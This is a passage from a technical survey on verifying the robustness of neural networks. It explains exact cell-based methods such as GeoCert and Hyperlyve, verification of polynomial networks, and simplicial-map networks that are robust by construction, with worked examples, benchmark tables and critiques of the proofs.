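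The example network has four cells around the point (0.2, 0), where its two switching lines cross. In the left cell, which contains the input, both units are off and f = 1. Only the first unit is on in the upper cell, and only the second in the lower cell. Both are on in the right cell. With l∞ distances, the search goes like this:

| Removed from the queue | Cell opened | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|
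| (start) | left | wall to the upper cell (0.1), wall to the lower cell (0.1) |
| wall between left and upper (0.1) | upper | wall to the right cell (0.2), boundary piece (0.6) |
| wall between left and lower (0.1) | lower | wall to the right cell (0.2), boundary piece (0.6) |
| wall between upper and right (0.2) | right | boundary piece (0.7) |
| wall between lower and right (0.2) | none | nothing |
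| boundary piece (0.6) | none | the search stops |

The boundary piece in the upper cell lies on the line x1 + x2 = 1.2, and its nearest point is (0.6, 0.6). The piece in the lower cell is its mirror image. In the right cell f = 1.4 − 2x1, so the boundary there is the segment x1 = 0.7. The robust radius is therefore 0.6. Branch and bound gave the same radius, but GeoCert found it in a single run, without guessing a value of e.

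GeoCert also accepts other distances. In l2, the boundary pieces in the upper and lower cells are about 0.849 away, and the piece in the right cell is still 0.7 away, at the point (0.7, 0). The l2 robust radius is therefore 0.7, and the nearest boundary point lies in a different cell. A search that stopped at the first cell with a second label would have wrongly certified a radius of 0.849. GeoCert avoids this because it removes the walls of the right cell, at 0.2, before any boundary piece.

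### Using a Lipschitz constant to skip cells

With distance as the value in the queue, GeoCert has to open every cell that reaches inside the robust radius, even those where the predicted class leads by a wide margin. Jordan and colleagues reduce this work with a different value, or potential:

φ(y) = ‖y − x‖ + min over rivals j of g_j(y) / L_j

Here g_j is the margin over class j and L_j is an upper bound on that margin's Lipschitz constant. A path from y must cover a distance of at least g_j(y)/L_j before class j can tie. The potential φ(y) is therefore a lower bound on the length of any path to the decision boundary that passes through y. The potential of a facet is the smallest value of φ on it.

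On the decision boundary the second term is zero, so the potential equals the distance and the search still returns the correct radius. The stopping rule also requires that the potential never fall as y moves straight away from the input. This holds because moving by t raises the first term by t and lowers the second by at most t. It can fail if L_j is an underestimate, and GeoCert might then stop too early.

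In the example, the margin f falls by at most 2 per unit of l∞ distance. The potential at the input is 1/2, the radius a Lipschitz certificate gives without any search. f is still 1 on both walls of the left cell, so their potentials are 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6. GeoCert can therefore certify the exact radius after opening a single cell, although the search has not yet shown that the value is exact. The upper cell adds a boundary piece at 0.6 and a wall at 0.7. The search ends with that boundary piece, or with the one in the lower cell, and never opens the right cell.

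The potential takes more computation than the distance because it requires a separate optimisation for each rival class. To reduce this work, one version of GeoCert computes one potential per cell instead of one per facet.

GeoCert saves further work by running an attack first. A counterexample at distance U shows that the robust radius is at most U, so the search can ignore everything beyond that distance. It can discard any facet whose hyperplane misses the ball of radius U. It can also use bounds on each z over that ball to find units that never switch there, since those units have no facets inside it. GeoCert thus also uses bound propagation, which reduces the number of linear programs while keeping the answer exact.

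### GeoCert on handwritten digits

Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with Fast-Lip and mixed-integer programming on MNIST. Fast-Lip bounds the Lipschitz constant of each margin near the image and divides the margin by that bound. Mixed-integer programming uses the switch variables of the previous section and forces each one to be exactly 0 or 1. The researchers trained two networks to tell ones from sevens, one with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 units and the other with two hidden layers of 20 units. The figures are averages over 128 random images.

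| Hidden units | Distance | Fast-Lip radius | Fast-Lip time | Exact radius | GeoCert time | Integer program time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | l∞ | 0.136 | 0.010 s | 0.191 | 1.30 s | 0.95 s |
| 40 | l∞ | 0.132 | 0.007 s | 0.187 | 4.03 s | 0.69 s |
| 70 | l2 | 1.289 | 0.010 s | 1.555 | 4.79 s | 4.03 s |
| 40 | l2 | 1.319 | 0.013 s | 1.607 | 21.85 s | 5.83 s |

GeoCert and the integer program agree on every exact radius. Fast-Lip certifies about 70 per cent of that radius in l∞ and over 80 per cent in l2, in roughly a hundredth of a second. The integer program is faster than GeoCert in all four tests, by a factor of 1.2 to 6, so these results give no reason to prefer GeoCert for computing the exact radius of such a network.

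GeoCert takes longer on the smaller network because more cells lie between the images and the decision boundary. In a separate test on 50 images, with the queue ordered by distance, GeoCert opened an average of 5.1 cells for the 70-unit network and 25.6 for the 40-unit network. The Lipschitz potential lowered these averages to 4.2 and 15.3. For networks trained on all ten digits, it lowered the average from 17.1 to 9.7 with 70 units and from 90.3 to 27.5 with 40 units. All these counts are far below the 2^70 on/off patterns that 70 units could have in principle. These networks may be unusually easy cases, though, because a penalty on the size of the weights during training pushed many weights towards zero.

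Exact radii also show how much larger than necessary an attack's changes can be. GeoCert's counterexamples were on average 31.6 per cent closer to the original input in l2 distance than those of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches specifically for small changes.

In a second experiment, Jordan and colleagues measured the largest l2 radius each method could certify in five minutes. They used a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, on which neither exact method could finish in that time, and reported results for five random images.

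| Image | Integer program | Fast-Lip | GeoCert | GeoCert's gain over Fast-Lip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.782 | 2.251 | 26% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.319 | 1.356 | 3% |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.501 | 1.620 | 8% |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.975 | 2.499 | 27% |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.871 | 2.402 | 28% |

GeoCert has the largest radius in every row, but the set-up favors it over the integer program. The integer program tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have returned 1.4 or 2.3 even if it was able to prove them. On images 2 and 3, the integer program's result is below Fast-Lip's, which suggests that the coarse choice of radii accounts for much of its gap with GeoCert. The improvement over Fast-Lip is more informative, because GeoCert starts from Fast-Lip's bound and raises it. In five minutes, GeoCert raised the bound by more than a quarter on three of the images, but by very little on image 2.

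The experiment shows a practical difference between the methods. Each run of the integer program gives a yes-or-no result for one radius, and the standard procedure starts over for the next. GeoCert keeps all its earlier work as the radius grows, and every intermediate value is a valid certificate.

### Listing every cell in a region

Some properties concern a whole region of inputs. For example, a controller for a robot arm may have to work from every position the arm can take. A program can then check the property in every cell of the region, so the order of the search matters much less.

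*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting the cells. A top-down method divides the whole region layer by layer, so it can't analyse any cell until the last layer is done. A bottom-up method starts from the cell around one point and moves to neighbouring cells, analysing each as it goes, and can stop at any time.

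Their own algorithm, polytope traversal, is bottom-up. To find a cell's neighbours, it reverses the cell's inequalities one at a time, keeping the others fixed, and uses a linear program to test whether any input satisfies the new set. If one does, the new set describes a neighbouring cell; otherwise, the reversed inequality was redundant and the cell has no wall there. The algorithm visits all the neighbours of the first cell, then their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every cell in the region.

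Reversing one inequality works only for units in the last layer under consideration. When a unit in an earlier layer flips, the formulas and inequalities of all later layers change too. Polytope traversal therefore lists the cells that the first layer creates, then the second layer's cells inside each of those, and so on through the remaining layers.

In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units has 91 cells in the square from −1 to 1. One cell has only four walls, so 16 of its 20 inequalities are redundant. A second network, with hidden layers of 10 and 5 units, has 20 first-layer cells, which its second layer divides into 41. The network is linear within each cell, so the user can choose a solver that suits the property. For robustness in an l∞ ball, one linear program per rival class is enough in each cell.

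Two other methods differ mainly in how they store the cells. Reachable Polyhedral Marching, by Vincent and Schwager, also moves across facets. It combines the network's layers into one set of inequalities per cell and uses linear programs to work with them. According to *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), Reachable Polyhedral Marching also computes sets of states that a controlled system can be kept inside, but this requires a piecewise-linear approximation of how the system moves.

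Edge subdivision, a 2023 method by Berzins, stores the corners and edges of the cells instead of their inequalities. It computes each unit's z at the corners and adds a new corner wherever z changes sign along an edge. On the square from −1 to 1, the first unit of the example network has z = −0.2 at (1, −1) and z = 1.8 at (1, 1). Because z is linear along the edge between them, the new corner is at (1, −0.8). The method then adds edges between new corners that lie on the same two-dimensional face. These steps are simple enough for a GPU to carry out on many edges at once. However, the output is a list of corners, and Yarbrough and colleagues need the inequalities for their checks.

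### Hyperlyve and the stability of controllers

Yarbrough and colleagues' program, Hyperlyve, lists cells to prove that a physical system returns to rest. The standard proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero at the resting state, positive everywhere else, and decreasing along every path the system can follow, much as a swinging pendulum loses energy to friction. Yarbrough and colleagues train a small ReLU network V to be such a function and then check whether it meets these conditions.

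V is linear on each cell, so its lowest value there is at a corner, and Hyperlyve can test whether V is positive by evaluating it at the corners. The rate at which V changes along a path is the gradient of V multiplied by the system's velocity. The gradient is constant within a cell, so the only nonlinear part is the system's own equations, which Hyperlyve bounds with linear relaxation and branch and bound. Hyperlyve adds any points that fail a check back into the training data and repeats the cycle until none are left.

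Its cell listing is nested like polytope traversal, with three main differences:

- When it crosses a facet, it flips every unit that switches there. Many units of a Lyapunov network switch at the resting state, so Hyperlyve can't assume that they do so one at a time.
- It finds the largest ball that fits inside the new cell, and discards the cell if the ball's radius is practically zero. A geometric routine called Quickhull then computes the facets and corners together, so Hyperlyve needs no separate linear program for every unit.
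- It hands each first-layer cell to a separate processor core, which searches the next layer inside it. Cells with different parents never overlap, so the cores don't need a shared record of what they have visited.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM) and with Relucent, the program by Gaines and Bi, on a 64-core processor, with a one-hour time limit.

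| Network | Inputs | Hidden layers | Cells | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-Index (database index) | 1 | 5 × 128 | 236 | 2.7 s | 105.2 s | 4.6 s |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 7 layers, 8 to 256 units | 280,217 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 77.6 s |
| Lorenz system, Lyapunov function | 3 | 2 × 24 | 8,222 | wrong result | 19.8 s | 4.8 s |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 3 × 16 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
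| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 6 × 50 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
| Epidemic model, Lyapunov function | 6 | 3 × 8 | 284 | wrong result | 3.0 s | 4.6 s |
| LunarLander (game controller) | 8 | 2 × 64 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
| Rejoin (aircraft formation) | 8 | 2 × 256 | 6,370,164 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 940.2 s |

Yarbrough and colleagues claim a speed-up of more than 150 times, which matches the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. RPM is about 44 times slower than Hyperlyve on the same network. On the three networks with fewer than a thousand cells, one of the older tools is faster than Hyperlyve. Hyperlyve's advantage is clearest on the two largest lists, which neither competitor finished in an hour. RPM's wrong results come from the Lyapunov networks, where many switching surfaces pass through the same point.

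Networks with the same number of inputs can have very different numbers of cells. LunarLander and Rejoin both have eight inputs, but Rejoin has four times as many hidden units and over 8,000 times as many cells. However, no network in the table has more than eight inputs, and Yarbrough and colleagues expect Quickhull to lose its advantage over linear programs as the number of inputs grows.

Hyperlyve's results show that a complete list of cells is feasible for many control networks, where a few numbers describe the state of the system. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, call complete lists generally infeasible even for small networks, which is too pessimistic for these cases. Their method explains why a controller chose one action over another, and it moves from cell to cell only until it finds the other action.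 A complete list is also more useful for control than for image classification, because the property has to hold on a whole region. The program therefore needs the cells anyway, and it can reuse them to check other properties of the same network. For an image with hundreds or thousands of inputs, a local search like GeoCert's is more realistic.

### Polynomial networks

Cells exist because ReLU is linear on each side of zero. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) studies networks whose units apply a fixed power, such as z² or z³, instead of ReLU. Each class score is then a single polynomial over the whole input space, and two classes tie wherever the difference of their scores is zero. This boundary has no flat pieces, so a verifier has to find the nearest point on a curved surface.

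At the nearest point x′, the straight line back to the input x normally meets the surface at a right angle, in the direction of the gradient of B. With an unknown multiplier λ, this gives

x′ − x = λ∇B(x′) and B(x′) = 0

For n inputs, these are n + 1 polynomial equations in n + 1 unknowns. Points other than the nearest one can also satisfy them, so the verifier has to find all the solutions and keep the closest real one.

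A network with two hidden units shows why. Let the units compute x1² and (2x2)², and let the margin be

B = 1 − x1² − 4x2²

The boundary is an ellipse, and for the input (0, 0) the equations have four solutions: (1, 0) and (−1, 0), at distance 1, and (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), at distance 0.5. The l2 robust radius is the smaller distance, 0.5. A solver that found only the first two solutions would return 1, twice the correct radius.

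Alexandr and colleagues find the solutions with homotopy continuation, which gradually changes a simpler system with known solutions into the system to be solved and follows each solution along the way. In their example, x³ − 1 = 0 turns into x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8 = 0, and its three solutions move to 2 and 1 ± √3i. The paths run through the complex numbers, although only real endpoints can be network inputs. In theory, the method finds every isolated solution.

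With more than two classes, the procedure solves one such system for each rival of the predicted class and takes the smallest distance. Alexandr and colleagues prove that this distance is the exact robust radius. The procedure doesn't need to check that the two tied classes have the highest scores. If a third class overtakes the predicted class on the way to the tie, it ties with the predicted class at a nearer point, and the system for the third class finds that point or a nearer one.

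The cost depends on how many solutions there are to follow, a number that algebraic geometers call the Euclidean distance degree. For a network with one hidden layer, power d and almost any weights, it is

d · (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1))

where m is the number of inputs or the number of hidden units, whichever is smaller. With squares this is just 2m. For an MNIST-sized input and 20 hidden units, squares give 40 solutions for each rival class, whereas cubes give 3,145,725. Depth increases the count as well. With three inputs and two hidden layers of 3 and 2 units, Alexandr and colleagues computed 36 solutions for squares and 333 for cubes.

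Most of these solutions are complex rather than real, so they are irrelevant to robustness. For very wide networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of inputs n, the expected number of real solutions grows no faster than d^(n/2), while the total grows like d^n. Homotopy continuation still has to follow the paths to the complex solutions. Unlike GeoCert, it also provides no certificate before it finishes, because an unfinished path could end at a nearer point. The deep networks in Alexandr and colleagues' table have three to five inputs, far fewer than an image classifier has.

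### Cells and branch and bound

Cell search and branch and bound work through the same cells in opposite directions. Fixing the state of every unit selects one cell, or nothing if no input produces that pattern. Fixing only some of the states selects a group of cells. Branch and bound starts with the largest group, the entire ball, and splits a group only when its bounds are inconclusive. Cell search starts with one cell and adds others, treating each exactly.

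Good bounds therefore favour branch and bound, because a single leaf can then settle many cells. This is probably the main reason α,β-CROWN can verify image classifiers with millions of parameters, while GeoCert's experiments stop at 70 hidden units. When the bounds remain too loose to settle a leaf, branch and bound has to keep splitting towards single cells. It may also spend time on activation patterns that no input produces, which a search across facets never visits.

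Yarbrough and colleagues tested a case where bounds fail. They gave α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the winner and runner-up of VNN-COMP 2026, the Lyapunov functions that Hyperlyve had proved valid. α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU and Hyperlyve on a 64-core processor.

| System | State variables | Hidden units in V | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 16 | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
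| Lorenz system | 3 | 48 | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | 42 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 143.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 5 | 24 | 139.7 s | over 1 h | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | 24 | over 1 h | over 1 h | 3.2–3.3 s |

These networks are tiny. The 24 units of the largest epidemic model could in principle have 16.8 million on/off patterns, but they create only about a hundred cells in the region. Yarbrough and colleagues attribute the difference in the table mainly to the system's equations. A verifier that works on the whole region has to bound these equations and the network together, and the joint bounds loosen quickly. A robustness claim about a ReLU classifier has no nonlinear part besides the network, so the table is weak evidence about how cell search would perform there.

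The advantage also depends on whether the claim is true. A verifier can refute a false claim with a single counterexample. Early in training, when V failed in many places, all three tools found one within about three seconds. Late in training, V for the robot arm failed in only one cell. Hyperlyve found the counterexample in 13 seconds and α,β-CROWN in 53 minutes, while Vibecheck ran out of time.

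## Can a network built from a triangulation be robust by construction?

The verifiers described so far work with whatever cells a trained network has. A designer can instead choose the cells first and build a network that is linear on each of them. Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues (2021), in *Simplicial-Map Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Examples*, join the training points into a simplicial complex and derive a network from it without training. Their main theorem is that, for a small enough radius r, such a network can be robust at every input. No classifier that labels every input can achieve this, so theirs leaves a band of inputs unlabelled.

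### From training points to scores

The construction first surrounds the training points with a polytope, whose corners get an extra label, "unknown". It then joins the training points and corners into a Delaunay triangulation. In the plane, three points form a Delaunay triangle when the circle through them has no other point inside it. In higher dimensions, simplices and spheres replace triangles and circles.

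Every point x of a triangle is a weighted average of the three corners, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. These weights are unique and are called the barycentric coordinates of x. The score of a class at x is the total weight of the corners labeled with that class. For example, if the corners are labeled A, A and B and their weights at x are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.2.

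The network computes a simplicial map, which sends each vertex of the triangulation to its label, treated as a corner of a second simplex, and extends linearly over each piece. Neighbouring pieces share a whole face and agree on it, so the scores are continuous. At a training point, all the weight is on that point, so the network reproduces every training label. If a label is wrong, the network also assigns that label to inputs around the point.

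Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2019), in *Two-hidden-layer Feed-forward Networks are Universal Approximators*, had already shown how to write a simplicial map as a network. For d inputs, the first hidden layer has d + 1 units for each simplex, and each unit computes one barycentric coordinate. The weights of these units come from inverting a matrix that holds the corners of the simplex. The second hidden layer adds up the coordinates that belong to the same label. The output layer checks that no total is negative and turns the totals into scores. Both hidden layers are linear, and the only nonlinearities are this check and a division in the output layer, so the result is not a ReLU network.

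The printed formulas need a correction when there is more than one simplex, because the second layer adds coordinates from every simplex, including those that don't contain x. The following check is not in the paper, whose worked example has a single tetrahedron. Suppose the inputs are numbers and the triangulation consists of the segments from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, with labels A at 0, B at 1 and A at 2. The point 0.5 has coordinates (0.5, 0.5) in the first segment, so both classes should score 0.5. But the network also adds the point's coordinates in the second segment, (1.5, −0.5), so A scores 0 and B scores 2.

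The remedy is to test the signs of x's coordinates in the first layer and use only a simplex for which they are all non-negative. The signs show whether x is inside a simplex, on its boundary or outside it. The network then computes the simplicial map exactly. *Sparsely connected neural network representation of Lagrange finite element function* (2026) uses such a test for a different purpose, to build networks that compute the piecewise polynomials engineers use to solve physical equations.

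### Why the first network is not robust

In an example from the 2021 paper, the training points are (4, 8) with label A and (8, 4) with label B. The surrounding polytope is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (15, 0) and (5, 10). The segment between the two training points is an edge of the triangulation, and its midpoint is (6, 6).

For any a between 0 and 2, the point (6 − a, 6 + a) lies on the half of this edge nearer to (4, 8). Its scores are

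½ + a/4 for A and ½ − a/4 for B

so its label is A. The mirror point (6 + a, 6 − a) has the same scores the other way round, so its label is B. The two points are 2√2·a apart. With a = 0.01 they have different labels at a distance of less than 0.03, and a can be as small as one likes.

Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues call a network robust to attacks of size r if no two differently labelled inputs are within distance r of each other. They prove that the first network is not robust in this sense, because every edge between two differently labelled vertices contains differently labelled inputs that close together. Any classifier whose ties form only a thin surface also fails, so a network needs a thick region of ties to meet the definition.

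### Collapsing a band around the boundary

The proof of the main theorem, Theorem 3, produces this region in two steps. The first step uses a continuous map g to move every input near the decision boundary onto the boundary. The classifier labels g(x) instead of x, so these inputs all end in a tie. The second step replaces g with a simplicial map, which a network can compute.

To define g, Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues split each simplex by barycentric subdivision. Each smaller simplex should then have at most two kinds of corner: confident corners, where one class has the entire score, and tied corners. If a simplex has both kinds, a point x inside it lies on exactly one segment from a point z1 of the tied face to a point z2 of the confident face:

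x = (1 − a)z1 + a·z2

Here a is the total weight of x on the confident corners. Let ε = r/‖z2 − z1‖, the fraction of the segment that lies within r of z1. The map is

g(x) = z1 if a ≤ ε

g(x) = (1 − a′)z1 + a′·z2 otherwise, with a′ = (a − ε)/(1 − ε)

So g collapses the first length r of the segment to the point z1 and stretches the rest to cover the whole segment. This is possible only if r is smaller than the distance between the confident inputs and the decision boundary. That distance is at most half the gap between the two closest training points with different labels. If two classes nearly touch in the training data, or one point has a wrong label, r has to be tiny.

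In general g is not linear on the pieces of a triangulation, so a simplicial-map network can't compute it exactly, but it can compute a simplicial approximation of g. The star of a vertex consists of the vertex and the interiors of all the simplices that have it as a corner. A simplicial approximation sends each vertex v to a vertex w such that g maps the whole star of v into the star of w. A classical theorem of topology guarantees that every v has such a w once the input triangulation is subdivided finely enough.

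For example, suppose there is one input, x, which runs from 0 to 8, with a training point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 8. The first network gives A a lead of 1 − x/4 over B, so the classes tie at 4. With r = 1, g sends everything between 3 and 5 to the point 4. It stretches the interval from 0 to 3 onto the interval from 0 to 4, and the interval from 5 to 8 onto the interval from 4 to 8.

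In one dimension, barycentric subdivision halves every segment. Three subdivisions on the input side give vertices at the integers from 0 to 8, and two on the output side give vertices at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The star of the input vertex 3 is the open interval from 2 to 4. Its image under g runs from 2.67 to 4, including 4. This fits inside the star of the output vertex 4, which runs from 2 to 6, so 3 maps to 4. The other vertices follow the same rule.

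| Input vertex | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Lead of A over B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The final network is linear between these vertices. It labels inputs below 3 as A and inputs above 5 as B, and the classes tie from 3 to 5. Any two inputs with different labels are therefore more than 2 apart, twice the distance the theorem requires. Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a similar one-dimensional example that has a single training point and the same numbers of subdivisions.

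The star condition prevents the approximation of g from introducing errors in the labels. If the final network labels x as A, the original classifier gives g(x) the same label. This is because the approximation sends at least one corner of the small simplex around x to a vertex w with label A, and g(x) lies in the star of w. Every point in that star has label A in the original classifier, since the other corners of its simplex either favour A as well or have A among their tied classes. The approximation can therefore widen the unlabelled band, but it can't change one label to another. The training points also keep their labels, because g fixes them and a vertex lies in no star but its own.

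### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem guarantees that no labelled input in the polytope lies within r of an input with a different label. This holds for test inputs as well as training points. A verifier's certificate covers only one chosen input, so the theorem is much broader in this respect.

It is weaker in another respect, because a small perturbation can still remove a label. In the one-dimensional example, the input 2.9 has label A and loses it after a move of 0.1, so no certificate with a radius of 0.1 or more exists there, although the input has to move more than 2.1 to get label B. The input 1 keeps its label under any move of less than 2. In general, finding the radius within which an input keeps its label requires measuring its distance to the band. A search like GeoCert's could do this, because the corrected network is linear on each simplex, but it would have to be run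 separately for every input.

Whether losing a label matters depends on how the system handles unlabelled inputs. If they go to a human reviewer, an attacker who pushes an image into the band causes a delay instead of a wrong answer, but a car that has to react to a road sign may not have time to wait for the review.

The theorem also does not limit how many inputs go unlabelled. A classifier that labelled only a tiny neighbourhood of each training point would meet the same definition for a suitable r. Judging such a network therefore requires knowing what share of test inputs fall in the band, and Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues report no experiment that measures this.

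### Two gaps in the proof

The next two checks are not from the paper. The first concerns the requirement that every corner of the subdivided simplices be either confident or tied. The example is a triangle whose corners have the labels A, A and B. Subdivision makes the triangle's centre a new vertex. By the paper's definition of a simplicial map, the centre gets the average of the three labels, 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. That is neither confident nor tied, so the construction of g doesn't cover it.

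The lemma that extends the labels to the subdivision uses a different rule. It averages the distinct labels, so A counts only once and the result is (½, ½), a tie, as g requires. According to the lemma, the subdivided network also computes the same function as the original network, but the two functions differ at the centre of this triangle.

The proof doesn't need that claim if we take the subdivided network, with the lemma's values at the new vertices, as the starting classifier. Every vertex is then confident or exactly tied, the training points keep their labels, and the rest of the argument holds. Only the decision boundary changes. In the A, A, B triangle, the first network's boundary is a straight line between the midpoints of the two mixed edges, while the subdivided network's boundary bends towards the A side and passes through the centre.

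The second gap affects the size of r. The map g measures the band along the segments from z1 to z2, which can meet the boundary at a slant. If they meet a flat stretch of boundary at 20 degrees and r = 1, the band extends only sin 20° = 0.34 to each side. The band is then 0.68 wide, so two inputs just outside it, on opposite sides, can have different labels and be only 0.7 apart, which contradicts the guarantee for r = 1.

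The proof shows that every collapsed point lies within r of the boundary, but the theorem requires something closer to the converse, that enough of the points near the boundary collapse. When the segments meet the boundary at right angles, the band is 2r wide, which is more than enough. Where the boundary is flat, any angle of at least 30 degrees is enough. But Delaunay triangulations can contain long, thin simplices, and barycentric subdivision tends to make them thinner. The proof allows any r below the distance between the confident inputs and the boundary, but that range therefore requires an extra condition on the shape of the simplices.

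The theorem still holds, because it only claims robustness for a small enough r. When the band has some nominal width, the inputs outside it that belong to A and those that belong to B form separate regions that don't touch, even when their edges are included. Since both regions are bounded, the smallest distance between them is greater than zero, and the network is robust to every attack smaller than that distance. The designer has to measure this distance, because the nominal r doesn't give it.

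### A simpler way to leave a gap

A classifier can also leave inputs unlabelled by refusing to answer when the winner's lead is small. Let G be a Lipschitz constant for every difference between two scores, and suppose that the classifier answers only if the winner leads by more than τ. If x has label A and x′ has label B, then F_A − F_B is above τ at x and below −τ at x′. It has changed by more than 2τ, so

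‖x − x′‖ > 2τ/G

This gives the same guarantee as Theorem 3, but with an explicit distance. The paper does not include this argument, which is a small extension of the Lipschitz margin certificate and applies to any network with a known G.

It also works on the first simplicial-map network, without subdivision. In the example with training points (4, 8) and (8, 4), the difference between two scores changes by at most about 1.02 per unit of l2 distance. A threshold of τ = 0.5 therefore keeps differently labelled inputs at least 0.98 apart. The training points keep their labels because the top score leads by 1 there. Thin triangles are a problem for this method too, because they make the scores change quickly, which increases G.

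Theorem 3 is therefore interesting mainly as an existence result, alongside similar results for networks that interval bounds can certify and for Lipschitz networks. It is hard to justify as a method for building networks, because the number of simplices grows exponentially with the number of subdivisions.

In a second 2021 paper, *Optimizing the Simplicial-Map Neural Network Architecture*, Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and colleagues tried to reduce that number by removing training points whose neighbours all belong to the same class as they do, then triangulating the rest again. The removed points don't affect the decision boundary. They tested this on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, which they had first reduced to points in the plane with UMAP, a program for visualising data. The number of triangles fell from 3,596 to 604, and the smaller network performed exactly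 as well as the original.

Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues prove that the pruned network gives the same output on every simplex with mixed labels, but leave a proof of full equivalence to later work. The experiment prunes the first network, not the subdivided one from Theorem 3, and includes no attacks. UMAP also makes any radius hard to interpret, because the distance between two points in its plane doesn't determine how far apart the images are. Even a correct guarantee in the plane would not limit the changes an attacker can make to the pixels.

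### Training the vertex values

All these networks reproduce the training labels exactly, so they overfit. In *Trainable and Explainable Simplicial Map Neural Networks*, Paluzo-Hidalgo, Gonzalez-Diaz and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2023) acknowledge that this and the computation they require have kept simplicial-map networks out of practical use. Their version triangulates only a subset of the training points, the support set, and gives each support point one adjustable number per class instead of a fixed label. The network averages these numbers, weighted by the barycentric coordinates of x, and applies softmax to get probabilities.

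Gradient descent then adjusts the numbers on the full training set. If s is the predicted probability of a class at a training point, y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ξ is the point's barycentric coordinate at a given support point, the derivative of the loss with respect to that support point's number is

(s − y)·ξ

A training point therefore changes only the values at the corners of the simplex that contains it, and the corners with the largest barycentric coordinates change most. The triangulation stays fixed, so the program needs to compute these coordinates only once.

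The new version also replaces the surrounding polytope with a sphere. For an input outside the triangulation, the network forms a temporary simplex from a face of the triangulation and the point on the sphere in the same direction as the input. The weight on the sphere's point counts towards no class, so the class scores approach a tie as the input approaches the sphere, but the highest-scoring class stays the same. An input far from all the training data, which the original construction might label "unknown", therefore gets an ordinary class label.

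In a first experiment with 400 points arranged in two spirals, test accuracy was 80 per cent with 5 support points, 93 per cent with 9 and 99 per cent with 95. On Iris, a data set with four measurements of each of 150 flowers, the network used all 112 training flowers as support points and reached 92 per cent accuracy on the quarter held back for testing.

Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues also compared the trained network with a ReLU network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units. They generated four two-class data sets of 5,000 points and averaged the test accuracy over 100 runs.

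| Inputs | Largest support set | Best smaller support set | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% (3,560 points) | 90% (626 points) | 91% |
| 3 | 76% (3,750 points) | 81% (413 points) | 80% |
| 4 | 69% (3,728 points) | 73% (316 points) | 72% |
| 5 | 77% (3,743 points) | 81% (1,699 points) | 80% |

The largest support sets include nearly all of the 3,750 training points and give the lower accuracy of the two columns in every row. With smaller sets, the network is about as accurate as the ReLU network. The test is modest, though, since the networks have at most five inputs and the ReLU network is small. For images, Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues recommend first reducing the data to a few dimensions, for example with UMAP.

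Training doesn't preserve the guarantee of Theorem 3. The proof starts from vertices where one class has the entire score, but softmax never gives a class a probability of exactly 1. The trained network therefore has no confident inputs in the theorem's sense, and the upper limit on r, the distance from those inputs to the boundary, is undefined. The network may also misclassify some of its training points. Nothing in the training procedure creates a thick band of ties, so differently labelled inputs can again lie arbitrarily close together. Paluzo-Hidalgo and colleagues still list robustness "under appropriate conditions" among the advantages of simplicial-map networks, but they neither prove it for the trained version nor test it.

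A designer could restore the guarantee in two ways that the paper does not consider. The first is to relabel the support points with the trained network's predictions and apply the construction of Theorem 3. The resulting network is robust for a small r, but it agrees with the trained one only at the support points, so its accuracy elsewhere might be lower. The second is to keep the trained network and return no answer when the top class's lead is small. Within the triangulation, the averaged numbers before softmax are linear on each simplex, so finding the largest gradient takes one calculation for each simplex and pair of classes.

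### The SIMAP layer

Choosing a support set and triangulating it remain awkward, and both get harder as the number of inputs grows. Gonzalez-Diaz, Gutiérrez-Naranjo and Paluzo-Hidalgo (2024), in *SIMAP*, avoid both steps by starting from a single large simplex that contains all the data. For n inputs scaled between 0 and 1, the simplex has corners at the origin and at distance n along each axis. Barycentric subdivision then splits it into as many pieces as the task needs.

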